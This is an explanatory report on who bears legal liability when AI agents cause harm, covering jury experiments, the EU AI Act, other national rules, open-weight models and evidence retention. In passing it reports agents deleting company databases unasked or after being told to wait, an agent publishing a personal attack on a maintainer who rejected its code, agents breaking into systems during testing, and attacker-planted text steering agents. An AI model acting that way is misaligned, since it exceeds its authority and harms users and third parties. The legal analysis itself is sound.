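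About 36% of participants assigned some fault to the AI in at least one scenario. For the data loss, participants did so in 37% of answers. Across all the scenarios, participants blamed the AI in 97 answers, and in 71 of these (73%) at least part of its share of the fault later went to someone other than the company. That part went to the user alone in 31 answers, the victim alone in 23, and both in 17.

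The 73% figure is based on the assumption that the company should absorb all of the AI's fault, as an employer does for an employee or a maker for a defective product. Jurors might reasonably scale up everyone's share instead. Nguyen and colleagues therefore also counted only the answers in which the victim or the user was assigned more fault than scaling would give them. There were 26 such answers out of 95, or 27%, which is better evidence that people actively move blame away from the company.

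One participant, judging a different $100,000 loss, first assigned 10% of the responsibility to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. With the AI left out, the participant assigned 25% to the victim, 30% to the company and 45% to the user. If the user had no money and each defendant owed only its own share, the victim would collect $30,000 under the second split. If the company had instead kept its original 40% and taken on the AI's 15%, the victim would have collected $55,000.

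Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for careless companies and users, which would let the victim recover the full amount the two owe from either one. In the example, the victim would collect $75,000 from the company. California already applies this rule to financial losses, but not to compensation for harms like distress. The rule doesn't help when blame shifts to the victim, because the victim's own share is still deducted from the total.

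Under the proposal, jurors might be tempted to invent a little fault for a rich company. In the third round, only 10 of 258 answers crossed a threshold that changed who would pay, versus 3 of 131 in the comparison group. The pooled results did show a small shift of 3.9 percentage points in victims' favour. The participants worked online, without lawyers, witnesses or other jurors to persuade them, so a real jury might behave differently.

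When participants in the experiment thought that one party had more of a duty or ability to prevent the harm than another, they gave that party at least as much of the fault in 84% of comparisons. This suggests how an agent's location could affect a verdict, although the experiment didn't compare hosted and local agents. A user who had turned off a laptop agent's safeguards would probably be blamed more than a user of a hosted agent whose provider never offered that option.

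## What do rules written for AI and agents require of each side?

Regulation sets duties in advance, whereas a jury divides the blame after an agent has caused harm. The EU's AI Act is the most detailed example of such regulation. Its strictest duties depend on what an agent is for, and only indirectly on where it runs. The fines for breaking these duties don't go to the people who lost data or money.

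### Providers and deployers in the EU

The AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says that the rules for AI systems and for general-purpose AI models already cover agents, but describes the Commission's views on them as "only preliminary".

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that the EU AI Act usually places one set of duties on the company that makes an agent's model and another on the company that supplies the finished agent. When a business uses Cursor with Claude, Anthropic is the model's provider and Cursor is the agent's provider.

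The European Commission's *Article 3* defines the provider of an AI system as whoever develops it, or has it developed, and supplies it under their own name, even for free. A business that builds an agent only for its own use can also be a provider. The definition of a deployer, or business user, excludes anyone who uses a system for a personal, non-professional activity.

Neither definition mentions where the system runs. A general-purpose model also counts as one "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market", so it makes no difference whether a company hosts the model or offers it as a download. Applied to the four arrangements, the definitions probably give these results:

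| Arrangement | Provider of the agent | Provider of the model | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted agent (Claude Code cloud session) | Anthropic | Anthropic | Business that uses it |
| Local agent with a remote model (Cursor with Claude) | Cursor | Anthropic | Business that uses it |
| Fully local agent (OpenClaw with a downloaded model) | OpenClaw's developers, unless an open-source exemption applies; perhaps the business that sets it up | Model's maker | Business that uses it |
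| Self-hosted agent (OpenClaw on a Hetzner server, with Claude) | As for the fully local agent | Anthropic | Business that uses it |

Hetzner has neither role if it only rents out the server.

Location has an indirect effect in the case marked "perhaps" in the table. A business that opens a cloud session is using a finished product, while one that installs OpenClaw on a server chooses a model, writes instructions and connects its own data and tools. According to AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents*, a company that develops an agent on another company's model and puts it into service under its own name may be the agent's provider. Installing a program isn't the same as developing one, but the more a business assembles itself, the harder it will be to argue that it is only a deployer.

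### High-risk uses and ordinary ones

The Act's strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. The examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets credit. Nannini and colleagues argue that an agent's treatment depends on the field it works in, the actions it takes and whose rights it affects. They classify a recruitment agent as high-risk. For a coding agent, they list only the Act's transparency rules, plus the EU's product cybersecurity law if the code ends up in a product that law covers.

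A coding agent that wipes a company's database would therefore normally fall outside the high-risk rules, however much damage it did. If the deletions at PocketOS and Replit had happened in the EU, they might not have breached any duty under the Act.

The provider of a high-risk agent must, among other things, manage its risks, protect it against attacks and design it so that people can oversee it. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it (Hennis, 2026, *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction*).

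Nannini and colleagues think the cybersecurity duty requires limits on an agent's access that are enforced outside the model, which in practice means by the harness or the account. That would rule out the set-up at PocketOS, where the agent was given written safety rules but also had a token that could delete everything. Their reading is an inference from the Act's general requirements, because the official technical standards that should spell this out weren't finished when they wrote. They also conclude that a high-risk agent can't currently comply if its behaviour drifts over time in ways nobody can trace. An agent with a lasting memory, such as OpenClaw, could have that problem.

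The duties are much lighter for ordinary agents. If an agent deals directly with people, its provider generally has to design it so that they know they are dealing with AI. Businesses that supply or use AI must also take measures to help their staff understand it, though a 2026 amendment clarifies that they needn't guarantee any particular level of understanding. Neither duty would stop an agent from committing its user to a sponsorship, but under the first, the other party would know it was negotiating with AI.

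### When a user becomes the provider

A business that starts as a deployer can become the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties that entails. Hennis lists three ways:

- It puts its own name on a high-risk system.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system.
- It changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

The third is the easiest to do by accident. Suppose a small firm uses a general-purpose agent to tidy its files, and then asks it to rank 200 job applicants. An AI system's intended purpose is the use its provider describes in the instructions, marketing and technical documents. If those documents rule out hiring decisions, the firm has arguably turned an ordinary agent into a high-risk one and become its provider. The same applies whether the agent runs in the cloud or on the firm's own laptop.

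A modification is "substantial" if the provider didn't foresee or plan for it in its original assessment, and it either affects the system's compliance or changes its purpose. Switching off approvals through a documented setting probably doesn't qualify, because the provider planned for it, but rewriting the harness to remove a check the provider relied on probably does. Users of local agents can make many more such changes than users of hosted agents, who can usually change little except the task and the settings.

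The original provider generally still has to give the new provider information and technical help, unless it had clearly specified that its system was not to become high-risk. Suppliers of tools and components for a high-risk system must also agree in writing on what help they will give. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, added fines for companies that neglect these duties.

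### Running an agent at home

The Act imposes no duties on a person who uses an agent for purely personal purposes. If Andrew Bird had lived in the EU, the Act would have required nothing of him when he asked OpenClaw to book his Pilates classes, even though the agent's actions affected a stranger. Sebastian Heyneman would have found it harder to rely on this exclusion, because a speaking slot at Davos looks like professional business.

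Whether a person using an agent counts as a deployer depends on the purpose of the activity. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act* treats making deepfakes and spreading them on social media as a personal activity, but it adds a limit for activities that bring the person an economic benefit. A freelancer who uses an agent to tidy family photographs and to edit a client's website is a deployer only for the website work. Conventus Law described the exclusion for personal activity as "narrower than it reads" when commenting on a draft of the Commission's guidelines.

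The exclusion protects only the user. Anthropic's duties as a provider are the same whether its customer is a bank or a student. Read literally, the exclusion doesn't help a hobbyist who builds an agent, because it covers people who use AI systems, not people who develop them. The hobbyist would have few duties anyway unless the agent was high-risk.

When a home user is outside the Act, often nobody has a continuing duty under the Act to watch what a fully local agent does. The user can still be liable under ordinary negligence law.

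### The dates after the 2026 amendments

The EU has delayed the high-risk rules, which were due to start in August 2026, because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The main dates are now:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | First eight bans on harmful practices, such as manipulation |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
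| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules; the Commission's power to enforce the model rules |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that generates sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material; marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses, such as hiring and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

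High-risk systems already on the market when the rules take effect are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. A provider that keeps redesigning a hosted recruitment agent would soon lose this exemption, while one that keeps selling an unchanged version for customers' own machines could retain it. This creates an odd incentive to leave systems unchanged, even though the unchanged version may be less safe.

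In the July amendments, a recital on the new ban on sexual images comes closest to mentioning where an agent runs. It suggests that providers "retaining effective control" over a system, such as through a platform or web interface, could be expected to follow up and report misuse. It also requires corrective measures to be reasonable given how the provider distributes the system, such as through an open-source release. This is sensible because a company can monitor its own servers but not a user's machine. The EU has not written the same distinction into the rules on agents that delete data or spend money.

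### Fines instead of compensation

A company can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for most breaches of the AI Act. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. The Commission's AI Office supervises an agent if the same company or group made both the agent and its model, as with Claude Code. National authorities supervise most other agents, such as Cursor running on Claude, and most business users of agents.

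The Act doesn't give an injured person a right to compensation. But a breach of the Act can help their claim under the new product liability directive, because a court must presume that a product is defective if it didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. This presumption helps only people whose losses the directive covers, so it wouldn't help a company that lost its customer database.

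Enforcement has barely begun. About three weeks after its powers took effect in August, the Commission began sending AI companies requests for information, according to Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI governance, who spoke to Jahangir (2026) for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reportedly received these requests. Stanciuc reports that the Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins by their agents during testing.

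### The liability directive that the EU dropped

The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a victim proved that the defendant had broken a relevant duty of care, courts could also have presumed, in some cases, that the breach caused the AI's harmful output. The defendant could have tried to disprove that presumption.

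The proposal didn't mention where a system ran, but its rule for private users would often have treated users of hosted and local agents differently. The presumption would have applied to a private user only if they had materially interfered with how the system operated, or had been required and able to set its operating conditions and had failed to do so. Someone who removed the safeguards from an agent on their laptop would have been more exposed to the presumption than someone who typed a request into a hosted one.

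The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 in an effort to simplify EU law and make the EU more competitive. In October 2026 members of the European Parliament argued over whether to bring it back. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to a phone charger and said people would hold the manufacturer liable if one exploded at home. She wants a law that also covers the testing and development of AI, which would address this summer's break-ins.

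On the other side, Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member who led Parliament's work on the 2026 amendments, argued that the AI Act already gives the EU a full set of rules and that parts of it aren't yet in force. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, has said repeatedly that the Act is enough to deal with autonomous agents. The split doesn't entirely follow party lines. Axel Voss, a centre-right German member, has criticised the Commission's enforcement of the Act, and Uuk describes him as one of those who see gaps in the law.

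Kokalari reasonably argues against adding new duties before the existing ones apply. But the Act doesn't compensate anyone, so it can't replace a liability law. The comparison with phone chargers also has a weakness, because the new product liability directive already treats software much like a charger. The losses it doesn't cover are mostly lost business data and lost money. Reviving the 2022 proposal would help people with those losses prove fault, but it wouldn't make AI companies strictly liable to them.

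### Singapore's framework

Singapore has guidance written specifically for agents. Its media and technology regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) in January. IMDA released an updated version on 20 May with new case studies and advice based on industry feedback, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

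The January version describes a chain that runs from model developers, through the companies that supply agent platforms or finished agents, to the organisation that deploys the agent and the people who use it. Companies that supply tools are linked to this chain but aren't a step in it. The deploying organisation stays accountable for what the agent does. Within that organisation, senior managers decide what agents may be used for, product teams test and monitor them, and security teams set the basic safeguards. Employees have to attend training, follow the rules and report problems.

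IMDA also advises that employees shouldn't be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves, and that a person should approve irreversible steps such as permanent deletions and payments. If the harness had blocked each deletion by Summer Yue's agent until she approved it, it wouldn't have mattered that her instruction to wait was lost.

IMDA recommends that organisations using outside suppliers settle in the contract who is responsible for security, performance and data protection. If the contract leaves gaps, they should reconsider whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and might, for instance, keep the agent away from sensitive data. A small firm that can't negotiate its contract can still reconsider the risk and limit the agent's access. If the contract caps compensation at $12,000, the firm can decide not to give the agent access to a database worth $50,000.

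The framework doesn't divide duties by where an agent runs. It recommends self-contained environments with limited access to networks and data, particularly for high-risk tasks such as running code. Hosted coding agents often run in such environments already.

The framework is voluntary guidance for organisations. Ignoring it doesn't by itself lead to a fine or give a victim a claim, although a court could treat the framework as evidence of what a careful business would do. It offers little to someone who runs a personal agent at home without a security or product team.

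### Britain and the rules on automated contracts

Data protection regulators in Britain, France and Spain have also published papers on agents, according to Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI*. In British financial services, the regulated firm generally remains responsible for work it hands to an agent. Reed and colleagues cite a 2026 review, written for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, that warned that regulators may be unable to identify who is responsible for some decisions made through AI.

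Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft funded, explain that a firm may not know the risks of the agent it uses because suppliers may keep known risks confidential or be unaware of them. Other risks appear only when several companies' products work together. The researchers propose keeping the user primarily responsible but extending regulation to the suppliers that contribute to the risk. This seems fairest for agents assembled from several companies' parts, whose user may be the first to run that combination.

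In England, ordinary private law governs compensation. In January 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, consulted on a draft statement of how that law applies to harm caused by AI. Such statements can influence judges but don't bind them.

The United Nations has a model law on automated contracts, which countries can adopt. It makes the user responsible for deals their automated system makes, unless the other side knew or should have realised that the system was acting in a way the user hadn't intended. Under that rule, the Davos organisers' claim against Heyneman would have depended partly on whether the offer looked like a mistake.

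### The American preference for lawsuits

The Trump administration prefers liability to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", according to *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Lawsuits deter companies only if injured people can win them. The main federal hacking law requires intent, tort law often excludes purely financial losses, and providers' contracts cap what users can recover. Stanciuc quotes Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, as warning that an agent might do what would be criminal if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". If he is right, relying on existing liability law leaves some victims without compensation, the opposite of what Bessent described.

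On 9 October the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told AI companies to report incidents involving their models and repair any harm, and warned that it would not tolerate delays. A warning like this isn't a statute, so it doesn't give victims a right to sue.

At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September, Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), explained why he refuses to treat AI tools as people. According to Hennis, he said that when companies had described a system as beyond human control, its audit trail later showed that it had been following instructions. The FTC can already act against companies that don't report data breaches, and Ferguson thought this power might also cover AI developers.

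Reuters took Ferguson to mean the developers who instruct agents, but Hennis argues that the same logic applies to whoever gave the instruction, often an employee of the business using the agent. It would then make no difference where the agent ran. This reasoning fits tests in which a company told its own model to attack a system, but it fits less well for Yue, whose instruction was to wait, or for PocketOS, where nobody had asked for a deletion. Ferguson was also giving a conference speech, not announcing a rule. The FTC can sometimes recover money for consumers, but individuals can't sue under the FTC Act.

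Two proposals in Congress would change the law on compensation. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have a bill that would make developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has released a draft that would make developers pay for harm even if they took reasonable care.

As Stanciuc describes them, neither proposal depends on where the agent runs, but the Hawley–Murphy bill could be harder to apply to local models. Users may be able to remove the limits built into a downloaded model, so a court would have to decide whether such limits are reasonable. Trahan's draft would avoid that question because it wouldn't matter how careful the developer had been.

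California's AB 316 stops defendants from blaming the AI's autonomy. Colorado's SB 189, which replaces the state's 2024 AI law from January 2027, covers automated systems that help to decide matters such as who gets a job, a loan or a home. It imposes duties on both developers and the businesses that use such systems, and the state's attorney general enforces them. SB 189 would not cover an agent that deletes a client's files, but it could cover one that ranks job applicants, whether that agent runs in a data centre or in the employer's office.

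## Who answers when the agent or its model is free and open?

EU law treats software that people share freely more leniently than software that companies sell. This matters most for a fully local agent that combines a harness written by volunteers with an open-weight model. No company runs any part of it and the licences disclaim all liability, so a person harmed by the agent may have no realistic defendant except whoever was running it.

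Free and open-source software has public source code that anyone may use, change and pass on. An open-weight model doesn't always fit that description, because its developer usually keeps the training data and methods private.

### What a developer gives up at release

Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't see how they use it, cut off someone who abuses it or trace an incident back to a particular copy. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, add that a developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models.

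A company can release a closed model's weights later, but it can't undo the release once people have downloaded them. OpenAI could withdraw a model that it hosts, but not its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b has more than 3 million downloads a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can require a company to recall a general-purpose model from the market, but that would not remove the copies already on people's disks.

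A released model keeps its safety training, but users can undo that too. Tse and colleagues cite research in which training on a few harmful examples removed a model's safety training, and in which training on harmless data accidentally weakened it. Someone who strips out a model's safeguards can also upload the result for others, so a hobbyist may be running a modified version that the original developer has never heard of.

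### The exclusion in product liability law

The EU's new product liability directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software that people develop or supply "outside the course of a commercial activity". The European Parliament and Council exempted this software to avoid hampering innovation and research. Contributing code to a project, or putting it in a public repository, doesn't count as supplying a product unless someone does so as part of a business. The directive normally doesn't cover releases by non-profit organisations either.

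The exclusion ends if the supplier charges for the software. It also ends if the supplier asks for personal data in exchange, unless it uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. Volunteers whose free harness collects crash reports solely to fix security holes would keep the exclusion, but they would lose it if they required users to share their contact lists and sold these to advertisers.

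If a company builds the volunteers' harness into an agent it sells, a person injured by a defect in the harness can claim against the company, but not against the volunteers. The same applies to models. MLex's *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU* gives the example of an automated car that hits someone because of a faulty AI model. The model's developer would be liable alongside the carmaker, unless the model was free, open-source and non-commercial.

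Volunteers can still face negligence claims under national law. American product liability law also mostly exempts them, because it generally applies only to those in the business of selling or distributing products.

An open-weight model may not count as open-source software under the directive. The directive describes software whose source code is openly shared, and a file of parameters isn't source code in the usual sense. A licence that bans commercial use also wouldn't give people the freedoms the directive requires. But the developer could still argue that a model file is only information rather than a product.

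### When a company gives its model away

Suppose a company charges for access to a model on its own servers and also lets anyone download the model for free. The paid service is clearly commercial, but it is unsettled whether the free download is too.

An injured person could point out that the directive covers products a business supplies free of charge, for example in a sponsoring campaign, because this still has "an economic or business character". Giving away a model to attract paying customers looks similar. The company could reply that, for open-source software, the directive mentions only supply in exchange for a price or personal data, and that people who download the model provide neither.

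The Commission has interpreted two other EU laws that raise much the same question. One, the Cyber Resilience Act, sets security rules for software. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Commission's July guidance, free software can be commercial if its supplier uses it to make money from other products or services. Merely offering optional paid support doesn't make it commercial, and neither does accepting donations without seeking a profit. Under the guidance, if a company sells a nearly identical paid version, its free "community version" doesn't count as placed on the market, though the company still has some duties for it.

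The second law is the AI Act, which has its own exemption for open models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow a developer to keep that exemption while selling optional services or a premium version, as long as the model is still free and usable without them.

The guidance therefore supports the company's position somewhat more than the injured person's. But it doesn't bind courts, and it interprets laws about security and regulation, not compensation. A court that wanted to protect injured people could reasonably ask whether the free release was part of how the company makes its money.

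### The AI Act's exemptions

The AI Act has one open-source exemption for AI systems, such as a finished agent, and another for general-purpose models. A system with a free and open-source licence is exempt unless it is high-risk, involves a banned practice or falls under the transparency rules, which cover systems that deal directly with people. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) calls this exemption "surprisingly limited". Kazeeva (2026) agrees in *Perspectives for Open Source AI* and adds that the Act doesn't define open-source AI precisely, which encourages developers to make "openish" systems.

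The Act's exemption makes little difference for agents. The transparency rules still apply to a volunteer-built agent that messages strangers. An agent that only tidies files is exempt, but the Act would impose hardly any duties even without the exemption.

Developers of open models don't have to write technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, and developers outside the EU don't have to appoint a representative there. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. To qualify for these exemptions, they must publish the model's parameters and information about its design and use, including its limitations. The licence must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model. A research-only licence doesn't qualify, nor does one that requires companies with many users to get separate permission.

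These exemptions don't apply to models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, whose effects could spread widely. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that developers must notify the Commission of such models and take steps to make them safe and secure, even if the models are open-source.

Some developers may be relying on the exemption without qualifying for it. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) suggests this because many models on Hugging Face lack basic documentation. It also found that publishers who mention the Act often try to shift responsibility to users in a couple of sentences, but such statements don't change whom the Act makes responsible.

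The July amendments to the Act, set out in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also treat tools and models differently. Someone who shares a harness under an open-source licence doesn't need a written agreement with a company that builds it into a high-risk system, but the developer of a general-purpose model does. This requirement seems hard to meet when the company has downloaded the model and the developer doesn't know the company exists.

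### One model, three users

Suppose a company outside the EU releases an open-weight model for free in 2027. When a disk is nearly full, a flaw in the model tends to make it delete folders that nobody has opened recently. In each of the following cases, an agent in the EU uses the model and deletes somebody's private photographs, which cost €2,000 to recover.

**A hobbyist runs it at home.** The hobbyist connects the model to a volunteer-built harness on a computer she shares with a housemate, and the agent deletes the housemate's photographs. His most realistic claim is against the hobbyist for negligence, for example in giving the agent access to his folders. She isn't liable under the directive because she wasn't using the agent for business, and the directive also excludes the volunteers. The housemate could use the directive against the model's developer only if a court decided that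 the free release was commercial, the model was a product and the flaw made it defective. Otherwise he would have to prove that the developer was careless in testing or releasing the model.

A hobbyist's agent can also damage someone's reputation. Yao describes a February 2026 case in which an agent in an OpenClaw-style set-up published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its code. The person running the agent had reportedly let it write blog posts and had not read this one before it went out. The directive doesn't cover reputational damage, so the maintainer would have needed another claim, such as defamation, most obviously against the person who ran the agent.

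**A start-up sells a photo-organising agent built on the same harness and model**, and the agent deletes a customer's photographs. The start-up is the manufacturer, so if the agent is defective, the customer can claim the €2,000 from it without proving carelessness. The start-up would struggle to recover the money from the volunteers, whose licence disclaims liability. If the model was released commercially, the customer could also claim against the model's developer.

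The start-up is also easier to sue for negligence than the developer. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) notes that companies that adapt other people's models have the same general duty of care as everyone else, and that the risks they introduce may be easier to foresee. The start-up knew that its agent would handle family photographs, often on full disks. If it also trained the model further, it should have checked that this hadn't weakened the model's safety training.

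**A cloud company offers the model as a paid service.** A customer connects her own harness to the hosted model, and the agent deletes her photographs. If the cloud company sells the model under its own name, it counts as the manufacturer. If it keeps the developer's name, it might still be the importer, because its paid service could be the model's first commercial supply in the EU. Even a company that only passes on another company's product can be liable if the customer asks who is responsible and it doesn't name a company in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month. Unlike the developer of a downloaded copy, the cloud company can also filter the model's output or withdraw the model, so it would look careless if it learned of the flaw and did nothing.

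*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which argues against restricting open models, says the directive makes cloud providers and platform hosts liable, as well as companies that sell or fine-tune the models. That interpretation seems too broad for a website that only stores model files or a company that only rents out a server on which the customer installs the model.

The table shows the main claims under the directive and under national law, and what would change if the agent had destroyed a company's data, which the directive doesn't cover.

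| Who runs the model | Private photographs | A company's data |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | Hobbyist, for negligence; developer under the directive, if the release was commercial | Hobbyist or developer, for negligence |
| Start-up | Start-up under the directive; also the developer, if the release was commercial | Start-up, for breach of contract or negligence; developer, for negligence |
| Cloud company | Cloud company under the directive, if it counts as manufacturer or importer; also the developer, if the release was commercial | Cloud company, for breach of contract or negligence; developer, for negligence |

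Axios asks who should pay when one company's agent, running on a cloud-hosted open model, harms a second company. In the EU, the injured company would have to prove negligence, which would be easiest against the business that chose the agent's task and permissions. In the United States, the injured company could also try a product liability claim against that business, if a court accepted that the agent was a product and the loss wasn't purely financial.

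### Should developers pay for what they release?

The case for holding developers liable starts with their choice to release a model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that what a developer does before a release matters more because the release can't be undone. Developers can also release a model in stages. Z.AI first let selected security partners test GLM-5.3, then offered wider access through its own service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Since developers know that people can remove safeguards, they can't easily call the results unforeseeable.

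While the EU was still considering the AI Liability Directive, the Future of Life Institute called for strict liability for general-purpose AI and wanted the new rules to include non-commercial open-source systems (Fernandez, 2023, *FLI Position on adapting Non-Contractual Civil Liability Rules to Artificial Intelligence*).

Opponents argue that liability on that scale would end the useful practice of releasing open models. These models let outside researchers check a developer's claims, hospitals and others keep sensitive data on their own machines, and people adapt AI to languages that large companies neglect. A developer that gives its model away earns nothing from each copy to cover possible legal claims and has no contract that caps what it owes to strangers. The person running the model decides which files it can reach and whether there is a backup.

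Some proposals would protect developers only in part. *The Open-Weight Paradox* reports that a 2025 paper for the R Street Institute, an American think tank, suggested broad protection for developers of lower-risk open models, such as educational tools. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that developers who join a private oversight scheme be shielded from tort claims over users' misuse, whether or not their models are open.

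Under existing law, a developer might argue that a user who defeats a model's safeguards breaks the chain of causation. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes that the developer would have to prove which user defeated the safeguards, and perhaps also that the safeguards were good enough. That is harder when the model has been downloaded, because the developer can't see how anyone uses it. The injured person has a similar difficulty. Anat Lior told Douglas, in *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, that open-weight models can make it hard to prove a causal link between someone's decision and the harm.

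Lior favours strict liability for now. She compares AI to a tiger, whose owner must pay if it escapes and bites someone, however careful the owner was. But if the model is open, the comparison could make the user liable, because someone running a model at home looks more like the tiger's owner than the company that released the model does.

Much of this debate is about deliberate misuse, such as retraining a model to help with cyberattacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says it is unclear who should be accountable when people modify open models to cause harm. In the three cases above, nobody meant to cause harm. The hobbyist could have protected her housemate's folders, but she was unlikely to discover a flaw that appears only when a disk is nearly full. The developer could have tested for it once for everyone who downloaded the model. That is a good argument for making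 developers liable if they release a model without reasonable testing or hide its known flaws, but a weaker one for making them pay for every deletion on computers they can't see or control.

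## Who holds the evidence of what the agent did?

Anyone who sues over an agent's mistake has to prove what happened, often on a computer that belongs to the other side. The provider holds most of the evidence about a hosted agent, while much of the evidence about a local agent is with the user, who can lose or change it. A third party whose files or booking disappeared usually starts with no records.

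### What a claimant has to reconstruct

Suppose an agent deletes a folder of photographs. A full account of the accident would need six records:

- the instruction the user gave
- the files, web pages and messages the agent read
- the version of the model
- the commands the agent ran, and their results
- the permissions in force at the time
- any approval the user gave

One missing record can decide the case. Without a record of the user's instruction, the provider can argue that the user asked for the deletion. Without a record of what the agent read, text planted by an attacker can look like the model's mistake. Without a record of the user's approvals, a court can't tell whether the user clicked past a warning.

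The model version matters because an expert may want to test whether the model tends to delete things without being asked. A provider may have replaced or withdrawn a hosted model by the time of the test, so a fully local agent is the easiest to test, as long as its owner has kept the model file. Even with the right version, the same prompt can produce different actions, so the expert would have to repeat the task many times and could show only how often the model makes the mistake.

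### Who has which record

The table shows who would normally hold each record, assuming that somebody kept it.

| Record | Hosted agent | Local agent with a remote model | Fully local agent | Self-hosted agent using a remote model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Provider; user can usually see it | User and provider | User | User and model company |
| What the agent read | Provider | User; provider has what went into prompts | User | User; model company has what went into prompts |
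| Model version | Provider | Provider; user may know its name | User, if they kept the file | Model company; user may know its name |
| Commands and results | Provider; user sees some | User; provider has what passed through the model | User | User; model company has what passed through the model |
| Permissions and approvals | Provider | User | User | User |
| Effect on another company's system | That company | That company | That company | That company |

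The evidence in the last row is often the best starting point for a stranger. The gym in Melbourne might have had a record of which account cancelled the customer's place on the waiting list, whether Andrew Bird's agent was running in a provider's cloud or on his own machine. Such a record shows that a request arrived, but not what Bird had asked the agent to do. If the agent used his ordinary login, the record may not even show that an agent was involved.

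### What the products keep, and for how long

An installed copy of Claude Code keeps a transcript on the user's disk. According to Anthropic, the transcript includes everything that passes through the agent's tools, such as file contents and command output. The default 30-day retention limit doesn't normally apply to sessions from the Claude desktop app.

The user can shorten the retention period to one day, stop the software from writing transcripts, or delete all of a project's records with a single command. The transcripts are unencrypted text, so a user could change one in a text editor. An employer can set the retention period on its staff's machines.

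Anthropic keeps its own copy of the prompts and outputs for 30 days for most business customers and for consumers who don't let the company train on their data. It keeps the copy for five years for consumers who do. Some large customers arrange for Anthropic to keep nothing, which leaves the transcript on the user's disk as the main record. Cloud sessions follow the same retention rules, and users can permanently delete a session's data, so the user of a hosted agent can also destroy evidence.

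According to OpenClaw's *Logging*, the software deletes its diagnostic files after 24 hours, and those files mostly leave out message content. OpenClaw keeps the conversations in a separate database for as long as the owner's settings specify. When the agent runs on a rented server, the database is there too, so an owner who cancels the server after an accident could erase the best evidence of it.

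Other fully local agents can also keep good records. Hermes Agent, which people run themselves, automatically saves every conversation and its tool calls, according to Nous Research's *Sessions*. But if the owner of such an agent deletes the records, no provider has a second copy.

Hosted agents don't always give customers a full record either. When OpenAI offered ChatGPT agent, now discontinued, it kept chats, browsing history and screenshots until the user deleted them, and then removed them within 90 days (OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* help page). Businesses could export logs of conversations, but not of the agent's individual actions. For its current workspace agents, OpenAI can store the instructions, the published versions, and metadata about each run and each call to an outside service (OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*). Metadata might show that an agent contacted a calendar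 service at 10:04, but not what it changed.

These periods are short compared with the three years the EU's product liability directive normally gives people to sue. If an agent deletes photographs on 1 March and their owner notices on 10 April, both the transcript on her laptop and Anthropic's copy may already be gone.

### What European courts can order

Under the directive, once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make a claim plausible, the court must order the maker to disclose the relevant evidence it has. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. Under the recitals, the maker may have to compile new documents from its records, and the court can ask for them in an understandable form. A claimant could therefore ask for a readable timeline of the session instead of thousands of lines of raw data.

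The court must also presume part of the claimant's case in certain situations:

- If the maker fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect.
- If the product was defective and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
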